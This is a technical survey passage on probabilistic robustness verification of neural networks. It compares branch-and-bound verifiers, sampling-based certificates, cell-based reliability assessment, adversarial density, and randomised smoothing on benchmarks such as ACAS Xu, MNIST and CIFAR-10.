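*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, a verifier that combines cutting with linear bounds. PV keeps a list of undecided boxes. In each round it takes the boxes with the largest probability, since deciding those narrows the bounds on the failure probability most, and computes linear bounds on each. It adds the probabilities of the decided boxes to the totals and cuts each box that is still undecided along one input. To choose that input, it tries every possible cut with interval arithmetic, which takes little compute, and picks the most promising.

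PV uses boxes because their probability is easy to compute exactly for many distributions, including independent inputs, mixtures, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution out of conditional probabilities. PV can also handle correlated Gaussian inputs, which are a linear transformation of independent ones, by adding that transformation to the network as an extra first layer.

A requirement can also combine several probabilities. Under one common fairness rule, a hiring network must accept disadvantaged applicants at a rate at least 0.8 times that of advantaged ones. If PV has proved that the first rate lies between 0.41 and 0.45 and the second between 0.48 and 0.50, the ratio is at least 0.41/0.50 = 0.82, so the verifier can stop without computing either rate exactly.

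Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probability under mild conditions. One condition is that the cutting rule eventually reaches every input. Their fastest rule doesn't guarantee this, but a variant that regularly cuts the longest side does, and it is about as fast. Convergence can still take a very long time. Computing the exact probability is #P-complete even for uniform inputs, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem.

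They ran PV on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. The largest aviation networks they tested were the ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units. For one safety property, they compared PV with ProVe_SLR, which computes the failure probability exactly, and with ε-ProVe, which gives an upper limit at 99.9% confidence.

| ACAS Xu network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour | Exact value and time | ε-ProVe limit and time |
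|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 3.61%, 65 s |
| 4,9 | 0–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.73%, 20 s |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 4.52%, 57 s |

The times for the exact method come from its developers, who had faster hardware. For the first and third networks, the limit PV proves after ten seconds is lower than the limit ε-ProVe gives with 99.9% confidence after a minute. Neither is a good way to get a precise number, though. For the first network, 100,000 random inputs would typically give a Clopper–Pearson limit of about 1.55% with 99.9% confidence. This is tighter than the limit PV proves in an hour, although PV's limit holds with certainty.

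In a second ACAS Xu experiment, Boetius and colleagues perturbed two of the five inputs by up to 5% of their range around 25 reference points and bounded the probability of each of the five steering commands. The resulting 125 problems took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most. An earlier verifier, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on average with better hardware.

Their own benchmark tests the fairness of networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With ten hidden units, PV needed less than 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. Because all the inputs are discrete, one could also try every combination. This was faster than PV with up to three inputs, but with eight there are 2.4 billion combinations.

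The size of the network had surprisingly little effect on PV's running time. With four inputs, PV took about as long for a layer of 10,000 units as for one of ten. Boetius and colleagues caution that larger networks predict no better on this task, so the border between the two answers may be just as simple in all of them. PV has to trace this border, so it could take much longer on a large network that had learned a more intricate one.

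The implementation also ignores floating-point rounding. The theorem guarantees the bounds only for exact arithmetic, so a safety case that relied on the last digits would need a version that rounds outwards.

### Cutting at the hidden units

For the one-unit network, cutting the square along the diagonal works much better than any division into boxes. If $x_1 < x_2$, the unit is off and the output is zero. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the unit is on and the output is $x_1 - x_2$. Neither side needs approximation, so the failure probability is exactly the area of a triangle, 0.125.

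BaB-prob applies this to deep ReLU networks. It starts with PROVEN's linear bounds, picks a unit that could be on or off, and computes new linear bounds for each case. These are tighter because that unit is now linear. BaB-prob sums the probability bounds over all cases to get bounds for the whole network, then splits the case with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds. A network has finitely many units, so the process reaches the exact answer if it runs long enough.

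Wang and Tsiotras tried two rules for picking the unit. The first takes the units in order from the first layer, so the linear description of the chosen unit is always exact. The second ranks the units by how much a cut should improve the output bound, and skips any unit whose own bounds leave its sign uncertain for more than 1% of the noise. The first rule worked better on fully connected networks and the second on convolutional ones, where it sometimes needed a hundred times fewer cuts.

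Each method had two minutes per problem on a fast graphics card. The correct label had to beat one randomly chosen rival with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of problems each method decided, whether the requirement was met or not. For BaB-prob, it shows the better of the two rules.

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob | Mean time, BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
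| Digits, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 0.25 s |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 65 s |
| Digits, 2 convolutional layers, 64 channels | 784 | 37% | 0% | 57% | 62 s |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% | 85 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 64 s |

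Cutting the inputs is clearly better with five inputs, but cutting at the units is better with hundreds or thousands. The image problems were mild, however. A ball of radius 0.02 contained 99.7% of the noise on the digits. If this is a Euclidean ball and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation per pixel is about 0.0007, or a sixth of one grey level in an 8-bit image.

The results also aren't deductive certificates, although BaB-prob's theory would allow them. Each case is now a region bounded by many slanted planes, and in high dimension its probability has no simple formula. Boetius and colleagues had said this was the obstacle to cutting at the units. Wang and Tsiotras estimated each of these probabilities from 100,000 random inputs, and calculated an overall confidence that exceeded 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the decided problems. When the confidence was too low, they kept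 the program running until it was high enough, without correcting for having checked it repeatedly.

Because BaB-prob's answer in this form is statistical, plain sampling is the natural alternative. By the zero-failure rule, 180 runs on noisy images without a failure are enough to support $\theta = 0.05$ at 99.99% confidence, for a network of any size. BaB-prob in this form shows that cutting at the units tightens the bounds, but it offers a tester little that this much simpler test does not. A fast way to compute, or at least bound, the probabilities of the slanted regions would change that.

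### Probability boxes and probabilistic hulls

A verifier that has cut the inputs into pieces can use the same pieces to bound the failure probability at any threshold. After the first round on the one-unit network, a quarter of the probability is on inputs whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, half is on inputs whose outputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and a quarter is on inputs whose output is exactly 0. For any threshold $t$, the probability of an output of at most $t$ is at least the total probability of the ranges that end at or below $t$, and at most the total probability of the ranges that begin at or below $t$. Such a pair of limits on the whole cumulative distribution is called a probability box. At $t = 0.5$ the limits are 0.75 and 1, so the failure probability is again between 0 and 0.25.

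Probability boxes can also describe inputs whose distribution is only partly known, which is useful when engineers have to guess it from little data. If each quarter of the square is known only to have a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the upper bound on the failure probability rises from 0.25 to 0.3 and holds for every distribution within these ranges. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) propagates probability boxes through ReLU networks, and its examples include ACAS Xu.

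Another line of work improves the choice of cuts. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use random inputs to locate the border between safe and unsafe inputs. They fit regression trees to these samples to divide the input space into regions, called probabilistic hulls, that are likely to be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The method then refines the division where the most probability is still unresolved, and produces a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour. They report a clear improvement over earlier methods on ACAS Xu and on a rocket-landing controller. The samples only suggest where to cut, so a bad sample widens the range but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

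Despite its similar name, the method Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) present in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* gives an estimate rather than a bound. They sort the values of each unit into categories, such as negative, zero and positive, and compute how probability moves between the categories from layer to layer. To get from a category back to individual values, they spread its probability evenly. The result describes an average case. It may be close to the true value but could be above or below it, and they point out that the method is not safe in the way classical abstract interpretation is.

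### A proved probability and a probable proof

A method can involve both probability and verification without proving anything about the failure probability. For a noisy 3, it is one thing to say with certainty that at most one noisy image in a thousand fails ($\theta = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0$), and another to say with 99% confidence that no image in the ball fails ($\theta = 0$, $\alpha = 0.01$).

PV gives statements of the first kind, and *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, gives statements of the second. Their method, PT-LiRPA, addresses the yes-or-no question of strict robustness. It estimates the range of every hidden unit from random inputs, rather than proving it, and then propagates linear bounds as usual. The estimated ranges are narrower than proven ones, so the verifier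 can settle problems that a fully deductive one cannot, but its verdict has a small chance of being wrong.

The one-unit network illustrates the source of the error. Its difference $x_1 - x_2$ can reach 1, but it exceeds 0.9 on only 0.5% of the inputs. A sample of 100 inputs has a 61% chance of containing none of these, and a range taken directly from such a sample would wrongly exclude any output above 0.9. More samples make the missed region smaller, but proving that it is empty requires a further assumption about how the network behaves between the samples.

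A bound on the failure probability remains true even if an attacker finds one of the rare images that make the network fail. A verdict of strict robustness rules out every attack if it is right, but if it is wrong, it puts no limit on how often the network fails. So 99% confidence in strict robustness cannot be used as a 1% failure probability in a risk calculation.

### Which networks are within reach

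Proving bounds on the failure probability is practical for networks with up to about seven or eight inputs, such as collision-avoidance systems, small controllers and classifiers of tabular data. For such a network with hundreds of units, the proof takes between a few seconds and an hour, depending on how narrow the bounds must be. The method can also prove that the failure probability of such a network is very small, provided that the failures are confined to a small part of the input space.

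PV can sometimes handle a larger number of inputs. In the tests by Wang and Tsiotras, it decided 94% of the problems in a set of convolutional networks with 400 to 800 inputs. But PROVEN decided 92% of the problems without any cutting, so in most of them the first linear bound was nearly good enough.

For image classifiers, the evidence covers small networks under weak noise, with a permitted failure probability of 5% and certificates that are partly statistical. Wang and Tsiotras left out some of the competition's networks that didn't fit in the graphics card's memory or contained unsupported layer types. None of these studies reports a proved failure probability for a classifier of full-size photographs. A tester who needs a guarantee for such a classifier still has to rely on random sampling and accept an $\alpha$ above zero.

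## Choosing the input distribution and covering the operating domain

The random-sampling tests described so far assumed a distribution to draw from, and most covered only the noise around single images. A post office that wants to know how many digits its classifier will misread needs a noise distribution that resembles its scanner's, and a way to extend the results from single images to everything the scanner will read.

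### Pixel noise and semantic changes

The usual choices for pixel noise are uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions. At the same standard deviation, Laplace noise takes very large values more often than Gaussian noise. Suppose noise affects a single number and the network fails if that number rises by more than four standard deviations. Uniform noise never causes this failure, because it stops at about 1.7 standard deviations. Gaussian noise causes it about once in 32,000 draws, and Laplace noise about once in 570.

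The shape matters less when every pixel has its own independent noise. The classifier's margin then combines small effects from many pixels, and their sum is roughly normal under all three distributions. The correlation between pixels matters much more. For example, a classifier might fail whenever the average brightness of an image rises by more than 0.06. If each pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 and all 784 pixels shift by the same amount, the classifier fails on 2.3% of images. If the pixels vary independently, the average brightness has a standard deviation of only about 0.001, and the classifier practically never fails.

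Rotation, blur and changes in brightness are called semantic perturbations, because they alter many pixels together in a way that has a physical meaning. If $T_a(x)$ is the image $x$ rotated by $a$ degrees, the failure probability is

$$P_{a \sim p}\big(c(T_a(x)) \ne c(x)\big).$$

An engineer can measure the distribution of one angle much more easily than the joint distribution of 784 pixel values, but the failure probability still depends heavily on the angle's distribution. If a classifier reads a certain 3 correctly up to a tilt of 20 degrees either way, its failure probability is one third when the tilt is uniform between −30 and 30 degrees, and 1.2% when the tilt is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8 degrees. The user has to supply this distribution to PRoA, the adaptive sampling method for such changes, and to CC-Cert (Pautov et al., 2022), which bounds the failure probability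 using randomly sampled transformations.

Noise can also depend on the image. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of camera noise that increases in dark areas and motion blur that depends on an object's speed. In both cases, a tester who adds the same noise everywhere would test the wrong distribution.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

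Testers are supposed to justify the noise distribution for each application, but Wang and colleagues consider this often infeasible. They propose taking the lowest probabilistic robustness over a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible noise distributions:

$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x, y) = \inf_{p \in \mathcal{P}} P_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big(c(x') = y\big),$$

where $y$ is the true label and NPPR stands for non-parametric probabilistic robustness. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains a single distribution, this is ordinary local robustness. If it contains every distribution within the radius, including those that put all their probability on one image, a single adversarial example brings the value down to zero, and the measure becomes strict robustness. A requirement that uses NPPR must therefore specify $\mathcal{P}$ as well as the radius.

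To estimate NPPR, the tester trains a small second network to generate noise that reduces the classifier's margin as much as possible. For each image, this network outputs the weights, means and covariances of a mixture of Gaussians. A draw from the mixture is a coarse noise pattern, which the program enlarges smoothly to the size of the image and compresses into the permitted range. The tester then applies the learned noise to test images that the classifier classifies correctly without noise, and counts the failures.

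The table gives the failure probabilities on CIFAR-10 when each colour value can change by up to 16/255. PRBench also scores networks under three kinds of noise, but none of them is learned.

| Network | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 23.7% |
| ResNet50 | 5.1% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 13.2% |
| VGG16 | 6.6% | 10.9% | 11.2% | 25.5% |
| WideResNet50 | 3.8% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 18.7% |

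Gaussian and Laplace noise give almost the same results, as expected when the pixels vary independently. The learned noise is far more harmful and also changes the ranking of the four networks. ResNet18 is the best under uniform noise but the second worst under learned noise.

The definition of NPPR is conservative, but the estimate may not be, because the learned distribution is only one member of $\mathcal{P}$ and another could be worse. The experiments show that the search does miss worse distributions. For ResNet18, noise that could adapt to the image gave a failure probability of 15.8%, while noise with the same distribution for every image gave 26.8%. The more flexible search should have found a failure probability at least as high, because its options include distributions that don't depend on the image. When the mixture weights depended only on the true label, the failure probability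 rose to 35.1%, well above the 23.7% in the table.

The ranking also depends partly on the search. The second network bases its noise on features that an image classifier extracts from the image. When Wang and colleagues gave it ResNet18's features instead of ResNet50's own, ResNet50's failure probability rose from 13.2% to 19.9%. With ResNet18's features used for all four networks, ResNet50 still has the lowest failure probability, but the range narrows to between 19.9% and 25.0%. An NPPR estimate is therefore good evidence that noise at least this harmful exists, but more harmful noise may exist too.

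A tester who can list the possible distributions can certify that the network's failure rate is within the limit. If the noise is one of five types, or any mixture of them, the tester can run the zero-failure test under each type and accept the network only if it passes all five. The five tests don't require a smaller $\alpha$. If the failure rate under the true mixture exceeds the limit, the rate under at least one of the five types must exceed it too, and the network passes the test for that type with probability at most $\alpha$.

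### Dividing the domain into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, move from single inputs to the whole operating domain by dividing the input space into small cells. If $w_i$ is the probability that the next input falls into cell $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, the probability of misclassification per input is

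$$p = \sum_i w_i\, q_i .$$

This is the same sum as for Musa's telephone service, with cells in place of operations. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to robots. Both papers demonstrate it on a task set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to classify points in a unit square:

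1. Choose the cell size. The two closest data points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the cells were 0.004 wide, which makes 62,500 cells. At this size, each cell should contain inputs of only one class.
2. Estimate the weights. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The height of the sum at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, gives $w_i$.
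3. Find the true label of each cell. If the cell contains labelled data, they all share one label, and the cell takes it. If the cell is empty, the network classifies random points from it, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. If the data in a cell have different labels, set $q_i = 1$.
4. For the other cells, estimate $q_i$ from random inputs, assumed to be uniform within the cell.
5. Add up the products, and combine the variances of all the estimates into an upper limit.

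The data for the second step don't need labels, so engineers can collect them cheaply from earlier products, simulations or trial operation. Developers usually balance the classes in a training set, so engineers should not simply reuse it for this step. For example, a classifier might misread 2% of 8s and 0.2% of all other digits. Its error rate is 0.38% on a balanced set, but 0.74% at an office where 30% of the digits are 8s. Dong and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to reweight data that don't match the expected use, or adding generated data.

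Both papers report the same results for three sets of points in the plane. The figures for digits and CIFAR-10 come from the first paper.

| Data | Test error | Plain average over cells | Weighted sum | 97.5% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens task | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
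| Digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% | none given |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | none given |

On the Siemens task, the weighted sum is higher than the plain average because the border between the classes, where most errors occur, runs through the part of the square where inputs are most common. On the digits, the weighted sum is almost two thirds lower than the plain average.

The upper limits in the plane are hard to believe. If the test points are a random sample from the operational profile, as the method assumes of its data, the test error estimates the same probability as the weighted sum. Yet the test error is nearly four times the upper limit on the Siemens task and nearly ten times the limit on the sparse data.

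The most likely cause is the labels of the empty cells. If the network gives a whole empty cell the same wrong label, that label wins the vote and the method records a failure probability of zero. This would also explain why the discrepancy is largest for the sparse data, where more cells are empty. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. That justifies the vote with two classes, because the correct label gets more than half the votes. With ten classes, a network could be right 30% of the time, three times as often as random guessing, and still lose the vote to a wrong label it chooses 60% of the time.

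The margins between the estimates and their upper limits are also too narrow. The variance formula treats the errors in different cells as independent, so in the calculation they largely cancel out over 62,500 cells. But neighbouring weights come from the same data points, so their errors are correlated. On the Siemens task, the bumps had a width parameter of 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell, so each data point affected thousands of weights.

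### Cells for images

Splitting the range of each of 784 pixels in half would produce about $10^{236}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. It reduced the digits to 8 numbers and the CIFAR-10 photographs to 16. They divided this compressed space into cells and tested only those with the largest weights, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. They ran the noise tests in pixel space, around images from each cell. At the reported 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell, the tests would take about 20 hours for the digits and 43 hours for the photographs.

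For the cells left out, they suggest assuming a failure probability of 1 if the assessment has to be conservative. If the tested cells cover 99% of the probability, the resulting limit is then at least 1%. To support $\theta = 0.001$, the tested cells must cover more than 99.9%.

Dong and colleagues instead test noise balls around randomly chosen data points, and weight each result by the estimated density at that point. If the data represent the operational profile, this counts the profile twice, because common inputs already appear more often in the data. A plain average would then be correct. For the earlier mix of 70% neat, 20% slanted and 10% faint digits, with each group equally spread out, the extra weighting would lower the average failure probability from 1.02% to 0.19%, because the faint digits would get very little weight.

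They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage, and to a real ground vehicle that reads five types of traffic sign. Each underwater image has 196,608 values, which the autoencoder reduced to eight. On the ground vehicle, the estimates stabilised as the number of balls grew, but they would also have stabilised with the wrong weights. For the underwater vehicle, they removed images with more than one label, so the result may not apply to scenes with several kinds of object.

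Noise balls also cover hardly any of the domain in high dimension. Two randomly drawn images are almost never within a ball's radius of each other, and the same is true of another person's 3 and any 3 in the data, so the new 3 lies outside all the balls. Almost all uniform draws from inside the balls are grainy images that no scanner would produce. The method therefore measures resistance to noise around known digits, and only the test data support extending the result to new handwriting.

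### Sharing out the confidence

A tester can avoid assuming that errors are independent by calculating a separate upper bound for each cell and applying the Bonferroni correction. If each of 100 bounds holds with 99.95% confidence, all 100 hold together with at least 95% confidence, even if their errors are dependent. If the weights are known, the weighted sum of the bounds is an upper bound on $p$. If the weights are estimated from data, the tester must also allocate part of $\alpha$ to the error in those estimates.

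For 100 cells with a limit of 0.001 each, the zero-failure rule requires the same 7,598 runs per cell as it did per image, or about 760,000 in total. For the 62,500 cells of the Siemens task, it requires 14,032 per cell, or nearly 880 million in total. Sampling inputs directly from the operational profile requires only 2,995 runs without a failure to support the same limit on $p$, but each input needs a true label, while the cell method needs only one label per cell. Cells can therefore save labelling work if a few of them contain nearly all the probability, but they require much more computation. A limit in every cell is also stronger than a limit on the average, because it holds even for users whose inputs all fall into one cell.

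### A guarantee for confident predictions

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) samples from the operating distribution without using cells. For each sampled input, it records the distance to the nearest adversarial example and the network's confidence, which is the probability the network assigns to its own answer. A verifier or an attack program, called the robustness oracle, provides the distance.

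For a radius $r$ and a confidence level $\kappa$, a counterexample is an input with confidence of at least $\kappa$ and an adversarial example closer than $r$. If the sample contains no counterexample, the theorem gives

$$P\big(\mathrm{dist}(X) < r \,\big|\, \mathrm{conf}(X) \ge \kappa\big) < \frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the probability of drawing a counterexample, and $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the share of inputs with confidence of at least $\kappa$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, this holds for every $r$ and for every $\kappa$ that enough of the sampled inputs reach. The required sample size is the smallest $n$ with

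$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon \ln 2}\Big(\ln\frac{2}{\alpha} + 2\ln(2n) - \ln\big(1 - e^{-n\varepsilon/8}\big)\Big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it takes 989,534 inputs to guarantee that fewer than 1% of the confident inputs are counterexamples. With $\varepsilon = 0.0025$ and $p_{\min} = 0.05$, 31,635 inputs are enough, but the limit rises to 5%.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula because the proof only uses the two recorded numbers. Every input becomes a point in a plane, and every pair $(r, \kappa)$ marks off a corner of that plane. The sample has to be large enough to hit every corner with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The zero-failure rule doesn't depend on the number of pixels either. For one pair $(r, \kappa)$ chosen in advance, it would need about 53,000 inputs to give the same $\varepsilon$. For a list of 1,000 pairs,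 the Bonferroni correction would raise this to about 122,000. The formula requires a larger sample, which is useful if a tester wants to choose the pair after seeing the results.

One sample also produces a curve that gives a radius for each confidence level. The probability that a new input is less robust than the curve indicates is below $\varepsilon$ times the number of steps in the curve. The curves in the experiments had at most 60 steps, and with 60 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound is 0.6%.

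Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantee in 230 trials on 40 networks for digits and CIFAR-10. The largest network had 9.5 million weights, and its slowest trials took about five hours on average. In 211 trials, the results on separate test images were consistent with the guarantee at every confidence level. The researchers attributed most of the 19 exceptions to two groups of trials in which the sample probably differed from the true distribution. Without these groups, 5 of 180 trials (2.8%) were inconsistent, compared with the intended 1%.

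The sample reached nearly a million inputs only because it was made by adding random noise to a much smaller set of validation images. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to this noisy data. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A second theorem extends the guarantee to any distribution within a total variation distance $\Lambda$ of the noisy one, and the limit then becomes $(\varepsilon + \Lambda)/(p_{\min} - \Lambda)$. In the stricter setting, $\Lambda = 0.001$ raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and $\Lambda = 0.005$ raises it above 100%. $\Lambda$ only needs to cover the difference in the recorded distances and confidences, which may be far smaller than the difference between the images themselves, but nobody has measured it.

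The guarantee also depends on the oracle. An attack program used as the oracle may miss the nearest adversarial example, so the theorem limits only how often that program would succeed. A verifier avoids this problem if it proves a lower bound on the distance to that example. Neither oracle checks the true label, so a misclassified input passes if the network gives nearby inputs the same wrong label.

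### One number or a whole curve

Tower robustness equals one minus the average failure probability that Wang, Webb and Rainforth defined. Mu and Lim derive bounds on it from tests of single images. If a share $A$ of the images passes a test with tolerance $\theta$ and error chance $\alpha$, the tower robustness lies between

$$(1-\theta)\,\frac{A-\alpha}{1+\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \theta + \frac{\theta A}{1-\alpha} .$$

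With $A = 0.9$, $\theta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bounds are 80.1% and 99.95%. A sign error in the derivation makes the lower bound looser than necessary. With the correct denominator, $1-\alpha$, it is 88.6%. The formula also treats $A$ as known, although in practice it is estimated from a sample.

Testing the average failure probability directly, with one perturbation per random image, is simpler and more precise. If the classifier misreads 102 of 10,000 perturbed images, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that probability is about 1.2% with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models*, a 2023 workshop paper, also gives guarantees for a random input with a random perturbation, using either sampling alone or sampling combined with methods for single inputs.

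The cumulative robustness function that Li and colleagues use also shows the fragile inputs. It gives the share of inputs whose local failure probability is at most $t$, for every tolerance $t$, while the measure of Robey and colleagues gives this share for one chosen $t$. For the mix of neat, slanted and faint digits, the curve starts at 70%, rises to 90% at $t = 0.001$ and reaches 100% at $t = 0.1$. The area between the curve and the 100% line is the average failure probability, here $0.3 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.099 = 0.0102$.

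If the local failure probabilities were exact, a sample of 1,000 inputs would estimate the whole curve to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. In practice, these probabilities come from the normal approximation described earlier, whose error has no stated bound.

| Approach | What it limits or estimates | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Probability of misclassifying the next input | Estimate with an upper limit, valid only if the cells' labels, weights and error model are right |
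| Sampling with an oracle | Share of confident inputs that have an adversarial example within $r$ | Statistical certificate, relative to the oracle |
| Tower robustness, tested directly | Probability of misclassifying a random input after random noise | Statistical certificate |
| Cumulative robustness curve | Share of inputs whose local failure probability is at most $t$ | Estimate |

### Conditions missing from the data

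All these methods depend on data from the operating domain, and a dangerous condition may be too rare to appear in that data. If fog affects one camera image in 10,000, a sample of 2,995 images contains no fog 74% of the time. A car's pedestrian detector that fails on every foggy image can then pass a test at $\theta = 0.001$. The certificate is still correct, because fog adds only 0.0001 to the average failure probability. But the failures all occur together in fog, when drivers are also least able to see the road. Kernel density estimation has the same problem, because it gives almost no weight to regions far from any data point.

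The remedy is to write a separate requirement for fog and test it on foggy images. If the network has no failures on 299 of them, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability in fog is at most 1%. If at most one image in 10,000 is foggy, failures in fog then add at most one in a million to the overall failure probability. A random sample would need about 3 million images to include 299 foggy ones. Engineers can collect or simulate foggy images on purpose, because the test only requires that they represent fog as the camera will see it.

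This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, but a tester can still bound the total probability of the others. If 10,000 independent images from actual use all fall under the listed conditions, the unlisted ones have a combined probability of at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Counting every unlisted input as a failure adds 0.0003 to the bound on $p$. The images must come from the same distribution as future use, so 10,000 images taken in summer can't be used to bound the probability of snow.

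## Random failures, deliberate attacks and the effect of training

The main objection to relying on probabilistic robustness is that a tiny failure probability gives little protection against an attacker. The noise and fog in the earlier examples arise by chance, but an attacker chooses the perturbation.

Suppose the digit classifier's margin falls in proportion to the pixel changes, every pixel counts equally, and the label flips once each pixel has moved by $r/2$ in its harmful direction. An attacker who knows the weights can compute all 784 harmful directions from a single gradient and needs only half the permitted change. Uniform noise causes the same error only if its 784 independent changes average at least $r/2$ in the harmful directions. This threshold is 24 standard deviations above the expected average of zero, and the probability of reaching it is below $10^{-100}$.

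Real networks show a similar gap. For PRBench, their benchmark of training methods, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. The network gave correctly classified images the same label after 97.64% of random changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The researchers then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every colour value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the image within the permitted range. After 20 steps, the network's accuracy was 0.0%.

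An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still try random noise. If one noisy image in a million fools the classifier, the attacker needs a million attempts on average, which take 50 minutes at 3 milliseconds each.

### Density and distance

Zhao replies that many networks operate where nobody is attacking them, so worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary. He connects adversarial robustness with security, and probabilistic robustness with safety and reliability. This answers the objection for a post office, whose customers want their letters to arrive, but not for a bank that uses the same classifier to read the amounts on cheques, because some customers would profit from an error.

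Baluta and colleagues argue that the failure probability is useful even when there is an attacker. They define the adversarial density as the share of inputs in the ball that are adversarial examples, which is the failure probability under uniform noise. Ranking two networks by this density can give the opposite order from ranking them by the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as they illustrate with a drawing of two classifiers.

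Suppose the ball in the drawing is a disc of radius 1 around the input. Classifier A errs everywhere beyond a distance of 0.6, so its nearest adversarial example is 0.6 away and its adversarial density is $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$. Classifier B errs only in a thin wedge that starts 0.2 from the centre and fills 5% of the disc, so its density is 5%. The two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders, so neither can replace the other. An attacker who can move the input by 0.5 will fool B but not A, despite B's lower density.

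Baluta and colleagues also point out that the distance is hard to measure. An attack gives only an upper limit, which a better attack may lower, and the verifiers available in 2020 could not compute a useful lower limit for large networks. By contrast, random sampling is enough to estimate the density.

They therefore propose a measure called adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which their tool PROVERO still certifies a low adversarial density. With their settings of $\theta = \eta = 0.001$, that means a density of at most 0.002 with 99% confidence. On 38 networks, they compared the hardness of 25 images per network with the smallest perturbation that each of two attacks needed. The average correlation was 0.858 for PGD under the maximum norm and 0.844 for the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack under the Euclidean norm. Across networks, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.98 for PGD and from 0.39 to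 0.99 for C&W.

Baluta and colleagues calculated each correlation between hardness and attack results across images on a single network. The correlations show that images which withstand more noise also tend to withstand stronger attacks on that network. They don't support the paper's conclusion that hardness can replace attack results when comparing the robustness of two networks. A second network could have twice the hardness on every image and still be vulnerable to smaller attacks. PRBench reports a similar case, in which training with uniform noise raised a network's robustness to noise of size 0.08 from 76.19% to 90.92%, but raised its accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack only from 0.0% to 0.05%.

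### Randomised smoothing

In one setting, a probability measured by random sampling does give a guarantee against every attack of a certain size. Randomised smoothing replaces a base classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$. To read an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label under this noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

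$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the label that $g$ returns. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. Since $p_B$ is at most $1-p_A$, a simpler and slightly more cautious radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

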